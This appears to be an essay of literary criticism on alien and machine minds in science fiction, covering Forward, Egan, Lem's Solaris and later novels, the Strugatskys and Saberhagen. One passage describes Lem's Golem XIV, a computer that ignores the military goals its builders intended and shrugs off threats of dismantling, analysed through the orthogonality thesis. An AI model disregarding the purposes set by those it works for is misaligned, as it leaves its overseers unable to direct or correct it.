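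Recording solves part of this problem, as it did for the doctor in Rosny's *Un autre monde*, who slowed the boy's speech down. The humans in *Dragon's Egg* have to speed their messages up, so they send text over a laser link at 200 million bits a second. The cheela receive 200 bits, or about five words, in each of their own seconds, which Forward calls a little slower than a person can read. The crew transmit the ship's library in half a day, which for the cheela is almost 1,400 years, or about seventeen lifetimes. The cheela appoint a Keeper-of-the-Sender to look after communication, and the office passes from one generation to the next.

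A recording cannot be interrupted, however, and people who are learning to understand each other need to interrupt constantly. The task is also much harder for the humans, who would have less than an hour to study any one cheela, while the cheela can spend generations studying one human remark. The cheela begin as savages, awed by the humans' mapping laser, and the humans become their teachers. Within about a day, the cheela have overtaken the humans in science.

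A difference of speed can therefore be a barrier to understanding even between minds that have the same motives and reason in almost the same way. The cheela are incomprehensible only in practice, since a human who lived a million times faster could presumably get to know them as well as anyone. Forward's figure of a million is also less certain than the calculations based on it, because how fast a creature thinks depends on how its brain is organised as well as on how fast its reactions are. The chemical reactions in a human brain are far faster than human thoughts, since each thought requires a great many of them in sequence.

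### Computing with tiles

The explorers in "Wang's Carpets" are people who exist as software. In the original version, according to the synopsis at Worlds Without End, they have sent a thousand copies of their community to different stars to refute a theory that the universe exists only for humanity. On a water world called Orpheus they find floating mats about a hundred metres wide. Each mat is a single folded molecule weighing 25,000 tonnes, made of about twenty thousand kinds of roughly square building block. The blocks at the edge trap fragments of molecules from the water and use them to make new blocks, so the mat grows outwards.

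One of the explorers, Karpal, recognises the blocks as Wang tiles, named after the logician Hao Wang. These are squares with a colour on each edge. They have a fixed orientation, and two can sit next to each other only if their touching edges are the same colour. Wang's student Robert Berger proved in the 1960s that no general method can determine, for every finite set of designs, whether unlimited copies of them can cover an infinite plane. His proof uses the tiles to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape of symbols, reading and changing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules.

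For example, a very simple machine starts at the left end of a tape of binary digits. At each step, it changes a 1 to 0 or a 0 to 1, then moves right. In a row of tiles, the colours on the bottom edges represent the tape now, and those on the top edges represent it one step later. One colour means "1, and the machine is here", and another means "0, and the machine is here".

Six tile designs are enough. Two of them copy a digit from bottom to top where the machine is absent. Two more fit where the machine is, and have the changed digit on top and a colour meaning "machine leaving" on their right edge. The last two have that colour on their left edge, so only they fit in the next position, and they mark the machine as having arrived. If the tape begins as 110, the rows above it read 010, 000 and 001, and at each step only one tile fits in each place. Someone can therefore produce a correct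 calculation just by matching colours.

Shawcross (2012), in *Wang Tiles and Turing Machines*, builds a set of tiles that does addition in the same way. Each row is one step later than the row below it, so the finished pattern has one dimension of space and one of time (lecture from the teaching site Complexity Explorer).

A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation if the right program is on its tape. Karpal finds that the carpets are universal too. When a piece breaks off, its edge is the program, which runs as the piece grows. Unlike the machine above, a carpet has no single point where the changes happen. Karpal compares it to many computers working in parallel on overlapping data.

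### The squid in the carpet

Karpal's friend Paolo is not impressed at first. He says any physical process can count as a calculation of some sort, including the movement of the water around the carpets. This is a serious objection, because someone free to choose any code can read almost any message into almost anything.

Karpal replies by showing what the carpet computes. He applies a Fourier transform, which separates a complicated pattern into simple repeating ones, to the row of tiles along the carpet's growing edge. The result has more than a thousand components that carry independent information, and Karpal treats each one as a dimension of space. In sixteen of these dimensions he finds things like coral, jellyfish and worms, which keep their form as they move. Among them are creatures he calls squid, which are clusters of billions of patterns in the tiles and exchange information by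 touch.

The transform is a standard procedure, not a code Karpal made up to produce squid, and what it reveals behaves regularly over time. These facts are a reasonable answer to Paolo, although Egan never says exactly what separates a real computation from an imagined one.

Each squid has a central organ that contains models of its neighbours' bodies and minds. The organ also models the squid's own mind, so the squid can think about its own thoughts. "I'd call that consciousness, wouldn't you?" says Karpal. Someone who thinks philosophical zombies are possible would answer that a being could have such a model of itself and still feel nothing.

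No one can meet or speak to the squid, because nothing in their world corresponds to the ocean or the explorers. The squid would also have been very easy to miss, since a chemist could describe every bond in a carpet correctly and still think of it as a huge carbohydrate. Before Karpal explains, Paolo regards the carpet as less advanced than a colony of algae, although everything he knows about it at that point is true.

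After the transform, Paolo still sees only a blur of colour. He borrows a program from Karpal that alters his mind so that he can perceive sixteen dimensions, and then sees animals in the blur. Kingsley died attempting something similar with a human brain, but Paolo is software and can be rewritten. This fits Egan's view that there is no limit to what a general intelligence can understand, although the squid are an easy test of that view, because Paolo lacked only a way of seeing them.

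### What a substrate settles

The three substrates differ enormously, but the minds in them want rather similar things. One explanation is that physics determines a mind's speed and senses but not its goals. Forward could work out from the size of a cheela's eye that it must use ultraviolet light, but he could not have calculated its religion, which he took from human history. Similarly, Hoyle derived the Cloud's surprise at finding life on Earth from gravity and starlight, but he gave it a scientist's curiosity without any such derivation.

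The SF Encyclopedia finds a "faith in the universality of reason" in many stories of the 1960s and 1970s about physically exotic aliens. The word "faith" also fits Hoyle and Forward, who assume without argument in their stories that minds in other substrates will be reasonable. Bostrom's point about evolved beings provides part of an argument for the cheela, but it applies less well to the Cloud, whose kind had no beginning.

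The substrate has a clearer effect on whether anyone notices a mind. The Cloud drew attention by darkening the Earth, while the squid would have stayed hidden from any visitor who only analysed the chemistry of the carpets. Very little is known about what the squid want. Karpal supposes that they are gossiping about their social relationships, as people might, but he has no way to ask them.

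## Lem's Solaris and the failure to understand, 1961

In *Solaris* (1961), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the alien intelligence is an ocean covering most of a planet. Unlike Hoyle's Cloud, which soon learned English and could tell people what it wanted, the ocean never speaks. When the story begins, people have studied it for nearly eighty years and still disagree about whether it thinks. Joanna Kilmartin and Steve Cox made the 1970 English translation from a French version and changed the names of two main characters, Snaut and Harey, to Snow and Rheya.

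### What the ocean does

The planet Solaris orbits a red sun and a blue sun. Their pull should make its orbit unstable, and the first astronomers to calculate its path expected it to fall into the red sun in about a million and a half years. Later observations show that its orbit is as steady as the Earth's. The ocean, a jelly several miles thick in places, seems to be responsible, because the planet's gravity varies with the ocean's activity. Humans in the novel can also produce artificial gravity, but only with nuclear reactions at enormous temperatures, and nobody can work out how a jelly does it.

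The ocean also builds huge structures. Explorers call one kind a mimoid, because it imitates objects. It will copy a cloud, an aircraft or a pole from up to nine miles away, usually enlarging it so much that the smallest copy is as big as a mountain. It does not react to people or plants, though it will copy a doll or a carved dog. On some days it barely responds.

A symmetriad begins when tens of square miles of ocean turn glassy and swell into a shining ball. The ball bursts, and its material forms a structure at least half a mile high whose two halves are exact mirror images. Scientists describe the result as an equation in solid form, and no two symmetriads are alike. The laws of physics sometimes fail inside them. Scientists who have entered a symmetriad believe most firmly in the ocean's intelligence.

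None of this proves that the ocean thinks. A human body keeps its temperature near 37 degrees without any knowledge of physics, and the ocean might steer its planet in a similar way. Some scientists in the novel explain the orbit roughly like this, using Le Chatelier's law, which says that a system in balance tends to counteract whatever disturbs it. The symmetriads are harder to explain without thought, although bees also build regular shapes without knowing geometry.

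### The rise and decline of solaristics

Lem gives the study of the ocean, which he calls solaristics, a long history. The narrator, a psychologist named Kris Kelvin, reads about it in books kept on a research station that hovers above the ocean.

The biologists of an early expedition regard Solaris's ocean as a primitive organism, like a giant cell. The physicists think it must be extraordinarily advanced, since it can move a planet. Others see only a rare geological formation. Civito-Vitta disagrees with all of them and proposes that the danger from the changing orbit forced the ocean to leap from simple chemistry to complete control of its surroundings, without evolving a brain.

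Scientists then try to make contact by lowering electronic instruments into the ocean. The ocean alters parts of the instruments, which start to produce floods of signals. Csicsery-Ronay (1985) points out in *The Book is the Alien* that the researchers then cannot know what they have measured. The same stimulus sometimes produces a violent response and sometimes nothing at all. Mathematicians find patterns in the signals that resemble structures in physics, and conclude that the ocean is a colossal brain, endlessly pondering the nature of the universe. Newspapers turn this into a "cosmic yogi", a sage who has seen that all action is vain and so keeps silent. But the ocean never stops transforming itself, which seems inconsistent with having given up on action. Other scientists think that it is mad, or senile, or a growth that formed from the bodies of the planet's former inhabitants.

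The ocean's attitude to people is just as unclear. For two years it reproduces parts of their instruments, then ignores them. When a rocket crashes and its nuclear fuel destroys all living matter within two and a half kilometres, the ocean doesn't react. It may be indifferent or may not have noticed.

Giese, a patient classifier who comes after the theorists, fills nine volumes with descriptions of the ocean's formations. He tries to avoid speculation, but the names he chooses imply theories. He first calls the extensors, moving ridges that dwarf the Grand Canyon, "tides", as if they were like those on Earth. Others suppose that extensors breathe, carry food, or convert one kind of matter into another. Experiments rule out all these ideas, and scientists now say only that extensors are fairly simple and last for some weeks. Giese believes that a mimoid is striving towards a perfect form,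 while his colleague Uyvens, looking at the same events, believes that mimoids are dying tissue that the ocean no longer controls.

Solaristics lists some three hundred regular formations, although the ocean rarely repeats itself. *Revisiting Solaris* (Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode, 2021) treats this as absurd, but the two claims are compatible. Meteorologists also sort clouds into types, even though no cloud ever occurs twice. Giese's types even allow some prediction, since a patch of ocean turns glassy about an hour before a symmetriad rises from it, but they don't explain why it rises.

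By Kelvin's time solaristics is in decline. He thinks that after 78 years of research "we had not progressed an inch", and administrators want to cut the field's funding. A scholar called Muntius has described it as a religion disguised as a science, whose followers wait for a revelation that will never come. Another, Grastrom, claims to find traces of the human body even in the equations of relativity. According to Csicsery-Ronay, Kelvin had made his name in solaristics with a similar comparison, finding patterns in the ocean's activity like those that human brains produce during certain emotions.

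### The visitors

Kelvin arrives at the station to find that one of its three scientists, Gibarian, has just killed himself. The other two, Snow and Sartorius, are hiding from something. Gibarian and Sartorius had been bombarding the ocean with X-rays despite a UN ban. Eight or nine days after the experiment, people who couldn't be there began to appear on the station.

Kelvin's visitor is a copy of his wife, Rheya, who killed herself ten years earlier after he left her. The copy knows only what he remembers of Rheya, doesn't realize she isn't the original, and cannot bear to be out of his sight. She heals from injuries almost at once. Under a microscope, Kelvin sees normal cells, proteins and molecules in her blood, but nothing where there should be atoms. The scientists conclude that she is made of neutrinos, although real neutrinos pass through almost everything. When Kelvin sends her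 into orbit in a rocket, another Rheya arrives with the same memories.

Kelvin at first hopes he is mad, because madness might be curable. He tests this by asking a satellite's computer for a set of figures and then working them out himself. The results match, so he accepts that the visitors are real. Csicsery-Ronay objects that Kelvin could have dreamed the satellite's answer too, which is true, but the objection applies to any test.

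Snow thinks the ocean searched the sleeping men's brains, found thoughts that each had suppressed, and used them like a recipe. It may have done so before. Decades earlier, Berton, a pilot looking for the lost explorer Fechner, reported a huge naked child lying on the waves, its body rising twelve feet above the water. Its gestures seemed unnatural to him, as though someone else were making them. Csicsery-Ronay suggests that the child came from Fechner's mind.

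Making a person out of neutrinos would take great ability, but it may not take understanding, just as a photocopier can reproduce a love letter without reading it. Balcerzan (1975) notes in *Seeking Only Man* that Rheya's dress has no fastening. Kelvin has to cut it open. Whatever made the dress seems to have copied an image of one without knowing that people have to get in and out of it.

Rheya becomes more than a copy, though, as she grows more independent and discovers what she is. She drinks liquid oxygen to free Kelvin from her, recovers, and later lets Snow and Sartorius destroy her with a device that breaks down neutrino structures. Visitors destroyed this way don't come back. Shortly before using the device, the men had beamed a recording of Kelvin's waking brain activity at the ocean, and Csicsery-Ronay sees a hint here that the message got through. But the new method of destruction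 could also explain why the visitors stopped returning, or the ocean might have lost interest, as it did with the instruments.

### The argument

Lem never sets out his argument in one place, but it runs through everything Kelvin reads, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Everything people know about the ocean's mind comes from what it does.
2. To say what an action means, people compare it with something familiar, such as breathing, copying or meditating.
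3. The ocean's actions fit several of these comparisons, which contradict one another.
4. More observation therefore makes the catalogue longer without showing which comparison is right.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several rival theories and isn't enough to show which is right. It happens all the time with people. A man at a bus stop who lets three buses go past may be waiting for a fourth, meeting a friend or sheltering from the rain. We can usually settle the question by asking him, or by knowing what people tend to do at bus stops. The ocean doesn't answer questions, and there is only one of it, so nobody can learn what such oceans tend to do.

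The evidence does rule out some theories. By Kelvin's time nobody thinks that extensors are lungs, and most scientists agree that the ocean is alive. If instrumental convergence holds, an agent with almost any final goal would want to keep its planet out of the sun, so the solarists could understand why the ocean corrects the orbit without knowing what else it wants. This assumes that the ocean is an agent, which they disagree about. Still, Kelvin's claim that they have made no progress is too gloomy.

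### Unknowable or not yet known

The solarists' long failure doesn't show that success is impossible. Archaeologists began digging up tablets in the Linear B script on Crete in 1900, and scholars proposed incompatible theories about its language for half a century before Michael Ventris worked out in 1952 that it was Greek. Unlike the solarists, he could assume that human clerks had written the tablets about ordinary things. But a new method might still make sense of the ocean, as Karpal's mathematics made sense of the carpet in "Wang's Carpets". Some philosophers also deny that any mind could be permanently beyond our understanding.

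Lem seems to have intended the stronger claim. In a book of interviews with Stanisław Bereś, published in 1987, he connected Rheya's appearances with Immanuel Kant's idea that we know things only as they appear to us and never as they are in themselves. This is a poor explanation of the solarists' failure, because Kant meant the idea to apply to everything, including the substances that chemists study successfully. Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode note that science also works well elsewhere in the novel, so the trouble must come from something peculiar to the ocean.

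Rose (1981) argues in *Filling the Void* that no author can portray something truly alien. We can imagine a flying pig or an intelligent star, but not a thing unrelated to anything we know. So Lem keeps the ocean as blank as he can and writes about the limits of human inquiry. Even then, Rose says, Lem cannot avoid metaphor, since writers from Homer to Melville have used the sea as an image of the infinite.

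Geier makes a related argument about language in *Stanislaw Lem's Fantastic Ocean* (1992). In a passage quoted by Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode, he says that the ocean can have no meaning, because the words that describe it have no real object to refer to. This is also true of Sherlock Holmes, but Conan Doyle told his readers what Holmes wanted. Lem wrote the ocean's behaviour to fit many theories and supplied no right answer for the solarists to find. The novel therefore isn't evidence of how likely we would be to fail to understand a real alien, but it does make it conceivable that scientists could collect good data for generations and never learn what they most wanted to know.

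Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode go further than either critic, arguing that Lem wanted to show that even the ocean's unknowability cannot be represented, and that critics who call the ocean unknowable already claim too much. This seems wrong. We can say that nobody will ever find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died, even though we don't know the number. Their account of Kelvin's feelings is more persuasive. They think he encounters the ocean through his body, in dread and a sense of presence, and that his theories contribute very little. But the feeling of being watched is weak evidence of a watcher. Kelvin first has it in an empty cabin within an hour of landing, after a colleague has frightened him, and many people have felt the same in a dark wood.

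### Mirrors and an imperfect god

Snow explains the failure differently. He tells Kelvin that explorers pretend to want contact with other beings, but really want to extend the Earth to the edges of the cosmos, or to find an idealised version of their own civilisation. "We have no need of other worlds," he says. "We need mirrors." The ocean has provided one, and the men see their own guilt and shame in it.

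Balcerzan calls one line of this speech, that we are only seeking man, the key sentence of the novel. In Kilmartin and Cox's translation, Snow speaks of a "psychic tumor", which invites a Freudian reading, but Lem objected to such readings. According to *Solaris (novel)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, he said that one critic had based his psychoanalysis on the English dialogue, and that the Polish text would not support it.

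Snow's charge concerns the solarists' motives, but a solarist without vanity would still face the ambiguous data that the argument from underdetermination relies on. His speech explains better than that argument why people kept choosing theories that flattered them, such as the one that described the ocean as a wise yogi.

After Rheya's death, Kelvin tells Snow about the only god he could believe in, one with limited knowledge and power that would develop over time and "saves nothing, fulfills no purpose". The two men speculate that the ocean might be such a god in its infancy. This would be one more theory that fits the facts, and Kelvin doesn't press it. Rose reads the conversation mainly as a sign that Kelvin has given up heroic goals, since there would be no absolute commands in a universe with an imperfect god.

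Kelvin then leaves the station for the first time and lands on an old mimoid. He holds out his gloved hand to a wave, which hesitates and closes around the glove without touching it, leaving a thin layer of air. The wave follows his hand upwards and falls back. He repeats this several times until the ocean stops responding. Explorers had described the same behaviour a century earlier, so it is one of the few reproducible results in solaristics. Kelvin decides to stay, believing that "the time of cruel miracles was not past".

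Critics disagree about whether Kelvin has learned anything. Rose thinks he has learned that the non-human exists and is ready for whatever comes. Patrick Parrinder, whom Csicsery-Ronay quotes, finds him tragic and absurd, and compares him with Gulliver, who ends up preferring horses to people. Doubinsky (2022) thinks he gradually accepts the absurdity of his task, and possibly of life.

Csicsery-Ronay thinks the novel can be read either as a story of successful contact or as a satire on the hope of it, and that it gives the reader no way to choose. He also argues that the hopeful reading contradicts itself. Kelvin would need a viewpoint outside human thought to see its limits, and he could have got one only from the ocean. Critics who say that he has learned his limits are therefore assuming that contact succeeded. But people can discover a limit from the inside. Someone who blows a dog whistle,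 hears nothing and sees the dog come running learns that there are sounds he can't hear. Kelvin could learn about his limits from the wave in the same way, without understanding it.

### Lem on the films

Lem disliked both well-known films of the novel, Andrei Tarkovsky's (1972) and Steven Soderbergh's (2002). He told Bereś that Tarkovsky had made *Crime and Punishment* instead of *Solaris*, because the film was about a man tormented by his conscience for driving a woman to suicide. Tarkovsky had removed most of the science and the questions about knowledge, and had added Kelvin's parents and an aunt. The ending, with a house on an island, especially annoyed Lem, because Kelvin in the novel stays on Solaris without any hope.

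Reviewers called Soderbergh's film a love story set in space. Lem replied on his website that a book about a man's love for a woman would not have been titled *Solaris*. He had wanted to "cut all threads leading to the personification of the Creature", so that contact could not follow a human pattern, but he added that it did take place "in some strange manner". He thus cautiously agrees with the critics who think that Kelvin makes contact. This is surprising, because he wrote on the jacket of a later novel, *His Master's Voice* (1968), that he didn't completely understand *Solaris*.

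Lem judged the films after seeing only twenty minutes of Tarkovsky's, though he knew its script well, and none of Soderbergh's. The SF Encyclopedia supports him on Soderbergh's film, which it describes as almost entirely about Rheya and Kelvin. But Lem's novel gave the directors good reason to concentrate on Rheya. Rose, who is as interested in the ocean as any critic, says that most of the novel's narrative power comes from the story of the visitors.

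## Swarms, signals and machines in Lem's later books, 1964 to 1986

Unlike the solarists, the scientists in Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) work out fairly quickly what they are dealing with, but it has no mind to contact. *His Master's Voice* (1968) is about a signal from unknown senders, *Golem XIV* (1973 to 1981) is about a computer that lectures its makers, and *Fiasco* (1986) is about a planet at war. The Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky wrote about aliens who have already left in *Roadside Picnic* (1972).

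### The swarm on Regis III

The Invincible is a warship that lands on the planet Regis III to look for its sister ship, the Condor. The crew find the Condor's men dead, although the ship still has plenty of food. They also find no animals anywhere on land. The killers are tiny metal machines, which the crew call flies. One fly is harmless, but a cloud of them can produce a magnetic field that wipes a person's memory and leaves an adult as helpless as a baby. The field also ruins the electronic brains of the ship's robots.

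In *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, Hayles (2020) summarises the explanation proposed by Dr Lauda, one of the scientists. Millions of years ago, a ship from another solar system landed on Regis III. Its living crew died, but its automata survived and could build more of their own kind, with changes from one generation to the next. That was enough for natural selection, because some variants would last longer and leave more copies than others. The machines competed with the planet's animals and with one another, and the winners were very small and ran on sunlight.

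Hayles explains the machines' small size by saying that a smaller machine needs less energy. This is incomplete, because a smaller machine also catches less light. Doubling a machine's length, width and height gives it four times the surface to catch light but eight times the bulk to run. A small machine therefore gets more light per gram, and could survive on sunlight where a big one would stop working. Lem says little about how the machines build their copies. Hayles mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann, who faced the same problem, imagined metal parts that float on a lake and assemble themselves.

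This history explains how the swarm can be skilled without having a mind. Flies that happened to gather and produce a magnetic field survived and spread their copies, because the field disabled animals and larger machines. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way, without knowing any chemistry. In the novel, magnetism can wipe human memories too, so the flies didn't have to learn anything about humans to disable them. Selection also left gaps in the swarm's abilities. The flies ignore a man whose brain already seems blank, and the navigator, Rohan, walks safely among them with a device that disguises his brain's activity.

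Hayles says later research has validated Lem's idea, since simulated birds and fish move as a flock or shoal when each one responds only to its four or five nearest neighbours. These simulations show that simple rules can produce coordinated movement, but not that a swarm could defeat a warship. She also credits Lem with predicting artificial life, a field that was not named until 1986. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* traces the idea of evolving machines back about 150 years, so it did not originate with Lem.

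### Why revenge makes no sense

The crew respond to the flies with increasingly large attacks. They send out their most powerful robot vehicle, which burns huge numbers of flies until the flies' field damages its brain. The crew have to destroy the vehicle when it turns on the ship. Lem.pl's *The Invincible*, a page on Lem's official site, draws the moral that machines, including our own, will fight by reflex until they destroy themselves, and that only beings who reason can stop.

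Revenge is a response to a wrong that someone chose to do, and nobody on Regis III chose to kill the Condor's crew. The flies cannot feel guilty, and punishment would not deter them because they could not connect it with anything they had done. According to Herodotus, the Persian king Xerxes had the sea whipped after a storm wrecked his bridges, and attacking the flies would be about as sensible. The Invincible's crew might still want to make the planet safe for later visitors, which would be prevention rather than revenge. But the flies are now part of the planet's ecology, and wiping them out would mean devastating all of Regis III, while people would lose almost nothing by staying away. Rohan concludes that "not everything everywhere is for us".

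Hayles sees a contest between two sets of values as well as between two forms of life. The humans risk another man's life to find out whether four missing comrades are still alive, while any fly can replace any other. She is right about the humans, but the flies don't value anything, not even the swarm.

Of the four kinds of difference, *The Invincible* explores the absence of consciousness. Its swarm does not plan or predict either, though the scramblers in Watts's *Blindsight* do. The humans understand the swarm quite well but still have to leave, so the book is not evidence that alien things are incomprehensible.

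### A letter that may not be a letter

In *His Master's Voice*, the Pentagon secretly gathers scientists to decode a stream of neutrinos from space that repeats one long pattern. One of them, the mathematician Peter Hogarth, tells the story. According to Csicsery-Ronay (1992), in *Modelowanie Chaosfery*, an essay in Polish on Lem's aliens, Hogarth shows that the signal is closed, meaning it has the structure of a complete object and does not refer to anything outside itself. He also shows that it is not binary. Its code is finer than human instruments can register, so the scientists never receive some of it.

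Even so, they discover that the stream slightly improves the survival of some large molecules that life depends on, so it may have helped life to begin on Earth. The physicists also treat a small fragment of the code as a recipe and make a new substance from it. For a while the substance seems able to move the force of an explosion to a distant place, which would make it a terrible weapon. Hogarth eventually finds that the effect has a short range and would kill the people who used it.

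The scientists can use part of a message without understanding it because chemical processes don't depend on anyone understanding them. In 1978 researchers gave bacteria the genetic instructions for human insulin, and the bacteria made insulin, although nobody could then read most human genes. But the researchers knew what insulin does in the body, and Hogarth's colleagues have nothing like a body to look at. A player piano will turn the holes in a strip of paper into notes even if somebody punched them to control a loom. In the same way, Hogarth's colleagues know that their recipe works because it produced the substance, but they don't know that the senders meant it as a recipe.

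Like the solarists, the scientists cannot settle the matter by asking, because any senders must have died millions of years ago. The signal also has no context to give them a clue. By the end they have several theories: the signal could be the legacy of the last civilisation in a dying universe, a core of information that no one composed, or a sort of cosmic secretion. They cannot test these theories because they cannot read enough of the signal. In a passage that Simons quotes in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, Hogarth compares the signal to "the plan of a cathedral sent to australopithecines".

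Hogarth nevertheless believes in the senders and thinks they deliberately made the signal unusable as a weapon. Le Guin (1977), in *A New Book by the Strugatskys*, says that Hogarth has glimpsed their moral grandeur. Hogarth's evidence is weak. Most physical effects would make bad weapons, and anyone studying the stream is bound to live somewhere life could begin. If the stream is natural, there were no senders to take precautions.

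The novel makes the signal incomprehensible, at least in practice, and leaves open whether there is a mind behind it. Lem's pessimism rests on a good argument, that a message can't be understood without context, but the argument applies only to a message that has none. Lem chose to make the signal closed and its senders unreachable. Senders who wanted strangers to understand them could begin with easy lessons, as Jarvis and Tweel did with pebbles, though Simons warns that prime numbers are a long way from everyday conversation.

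### Objects left by the road

In *Roadside Picnic*, aliens have landed in six places on Earth, now called Zones, and left without anyone seeing them. Smugglers called stalkers risk horrible deaths to steal the objects left there. These objects include empties, which are pairs of copper discs with a gap between them that nothing can close, and pins that sometimes give off coloured sparks when squeezed. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012) quotes a scene in which the hero, a stalker called Redrick, tries out some pins in the dark. He admires the sparks and knows from the scientific reports that they must mean something.

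Some of the objects are useful, including batteries that run cars and never go flat. Le Guin points out that the scientists cannot tell whether they are using anything for its proper purpose, and may be like people using Geiger counters as hand-axes. Hogarth's physicists have the same problem with their substance, though the scientists in the Zones at least have whole objects to study.

One scientist, Valentine Pilman, suggests that the aliens stopped for a picnic, and that humans are like the animals that creep out after the campers leave and find "apple cores, candy wrappers, charred remains of the campfire". If he is right, the objects contain no message. People might still learn how they work, as a clever enough animal could learn something about engines from an old spark plug. Pilman also mentions a theory, which fits the evidence equally well, that the aliens scattered the objects on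 purpose so that humans would study them, advance, and send back a signal.

Simons reads *Roadside Picnic* as a story of radical failure in which the aliens had no interest in us at all. According to Centauri Dreams, it conveys the inexplicably alien better than almost any other novel. The visitors' motives are certainly unknowable in practice, but the novel doesn't show that those motives were strange. The picnic theory compares the visitors to campers who ignore beetles, which is very human behavior, so it makes the aliens rather familiar. Le Guin compares the book with *His Master's Voice*, where the senders seem to care what people do with their message. The Strugatskys' visitors took no precautions, so people are left to decide how to use the objects.

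### The computer that gives lectures

The computer in Golem XIV talks far more than the senders or the visitors. Lem presents the book as a set of documents: a foreword, two of the computer's lectures and an afterword. The American military has built a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its strategy. Golem XIV tells the military that it has no interest in military doctrine or in America's place in the world, and doesn't change its position when threatened with being dismantled. The military hands it over to scientists, and it starts to lecture them.

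Golem says that it is not a person. In its account, evolution attached personality to the human intellect because fears, loyalties and ambitions help a body survive and reproduce. An intellect without that history does not need a personality. Golem puts on a character for conversation because people find it hard to talk to something without one. It also tells them that evolution never aimed to produce humans, and that organisms are only the means by which the genetic code passes itself on.

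In the later lecture, Golem claims that intelligence comes in levels separated by gaps, and that no mind can understand the levels above its own. To climb, a mind must rebuild itself without knowing what it will become. Humans are on a low level, Golem is on a higher one, and there may be minds as far above Golem as Golem is above us.

In the book, Golem's motives differ from ours, and its mind is also incomprehensible to us in principle. Its claim about personality is plausible, since a chess program can play brilliantly without taking pride in winning. But Golem chooses to lecture and picks its own subjects, which suggests that it wants something. If so, its calm about being dismantled is puzzling, given instrumental convergence. Its loss of interest in strategy is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because its builders may never have succeeded in giving it the goal they intended.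 The story doesn't require that a great intellect must outgrow petty aims.

Golem's claim about levels has less support, since it rests on an analogy with animals, which cannot understand us, and on Golem's own word. Lem had once told Csicsery-Ronay that he believed a lot of what Golem says. When Csicsery-Ronay (1986) asked him about this in *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, Lem said he put some faith in Golem's ideas because they extended real successes in computer science. He added that Golem was only supposing, and that "I merely supposed about his suppositions".

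In the same interview, Lem calls geniuses such as Hogarth half-illusions, because he never shows the mathematics that made Hogarth famous. He also has to leave out whatever in Golem is beyond human understanding.

### An armed embassy

In *Fiasco*, humans travel to the planet Quinta because its civilisation seems to be at the right stage for contact. It has technology, but has not yet destroyed itself or cut itself off. When the crew arrive, they find signs throughout the Quintan solar system of a war that seems to involve only self-steering satellites, artificial viruses and other automatic weapons. They give up their plan to announce themselves, and hide.

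In *Fiasco* (1986), the human crew hide their ship as a reasonable precaution, but this makes them look like enemies. The Quintans either do not answer the crew's messages or answer with force. The crew destroy the Quintans' moon and project giant messages onto the clouds. Finally the Quintans let one man land, and the crew threaten to bomb the surface if he doesn't report back in time. He looks for Quintans and sees only structures like termite hills. By the time he realises that the mounds are the Quintans, he has missed the deadline, and the ship destroys them.

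Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that the main point of *Fiasco* was what happens when two sides distrust each other and each does all it can to avoid being overtaken. When each must decide whether to arm, being unarmed is dangerous if the other side arms, and being armed is an advantage if it doesn't. Each therefore arms, and both end up in more danger than if neither had. The argument is sound if each side cares only about its own security and cannot trust any promise. It works just as well for two human countries, and Lem was talking about the Cold War and terrorism when he made it.

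We therefore learn less about alien minds from Quinta than from Solaris. Leinster's crews in "First Contact" were just as suspicious, but each knew what the other feared, so they could agree to swap ships. Lem's humans cannot offer the Quintans a similar bargain because they don't know what the Quintans would accept. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that nobody distinguishes the Quintans from their landscape and technology until the final scene.

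The argument explains why both sides arm, but to bring about the destruction Lem also needs a man who loses track of time and a captain who carries out his threat. With a longer deadline, the humans would have learned what the mounds were and might have begun to talk to them.

According to its abstract, *Not Welcome Here* (2023), which reads *The Invincible* and *Fiasco* together, argues that Lem shows our idea of mind to be narrow and human-centred, while engineering and the range of designs open to evolution act as fixed points. This fits both books. Lauda can reconstruct the history of the flies because machines anywhere need energy. The crew at Quinta can recognise weapons for a similar reason, but they cannot tell from a weapon who made it.

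### Lem's pessimism

Simons thinks Lem takes his pessimism too far, to the point of fatalism about contact. He argues that people can sometimes build the concepts they need to understand something completely new. One of his examples is electromagnetism. After Hans Christian Ørsted discovered in 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle, physicists had no adequate language even for describing their results. Researchers such as Ampère and Faraday found one by trying things out.

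This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a lack of concepts must be permanent. It is a weaker answer to *Fiasco*, because the aliens in that novel hide from the humans and shoot at them, which electric currents don't do to physicists. Simons himself begins with a joke by the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who wrote that if Aphrodite existed she would not sit still for a test of reproducible effects.

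Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that when he started *Solaris* he didn't know that the planet would have an ocean, let alone that the attempts at contact would fail. But he came to believe that contact would fail in the real universe too. In one of his last e-mails to the critic Peter Swirski, he wrote that meaningful contact with extraterrestrial intelligence "is simply not possible", because life and civilisations can evolve in an almost limitless variety of ways.

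The variety makes it unlikely that any two species will be much alike. They may still have something in common, and a few shared concerns, such as energy or safety, might be enough to begin a conversation. The flies of Regis III evolved about as differently from us as Lem could imagine, yet Lauda worked out how they came about. He did so without any contact, however, so his success is consistent with Lem's e-mail.

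## Saberhagen's Berserkers and machines with one purpose, 1953 to 2003

The American writer Fred Saberhagen invented the Berserkers in 1963, a year before Lem published *The Invincible*. Like the flies of Regis III, they are machines that have outlived their makers, but they have a single goal, to destroy all life, whereas the flies have none. In the later stories, an alien species called the Builders made them for a war at about the time of our Old Stone Age. The Berserkers wiped out the enemy and soon afterwards the Builders, who had either failed to exempt themselves or lost the exemption through a fault. Since then the machines have repaired themselves, built more of their kind at automated bases, and crossed the galaxy killing whatever life they find.

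The Berserkers want to kill every living thing, down to the grass, as an end in itself. No human wants that, but they are otherwise easy to understand. They learn human languages, make offers, and sometimes spare collaborators, called goodlife, because a live traitor can help them kill more people.

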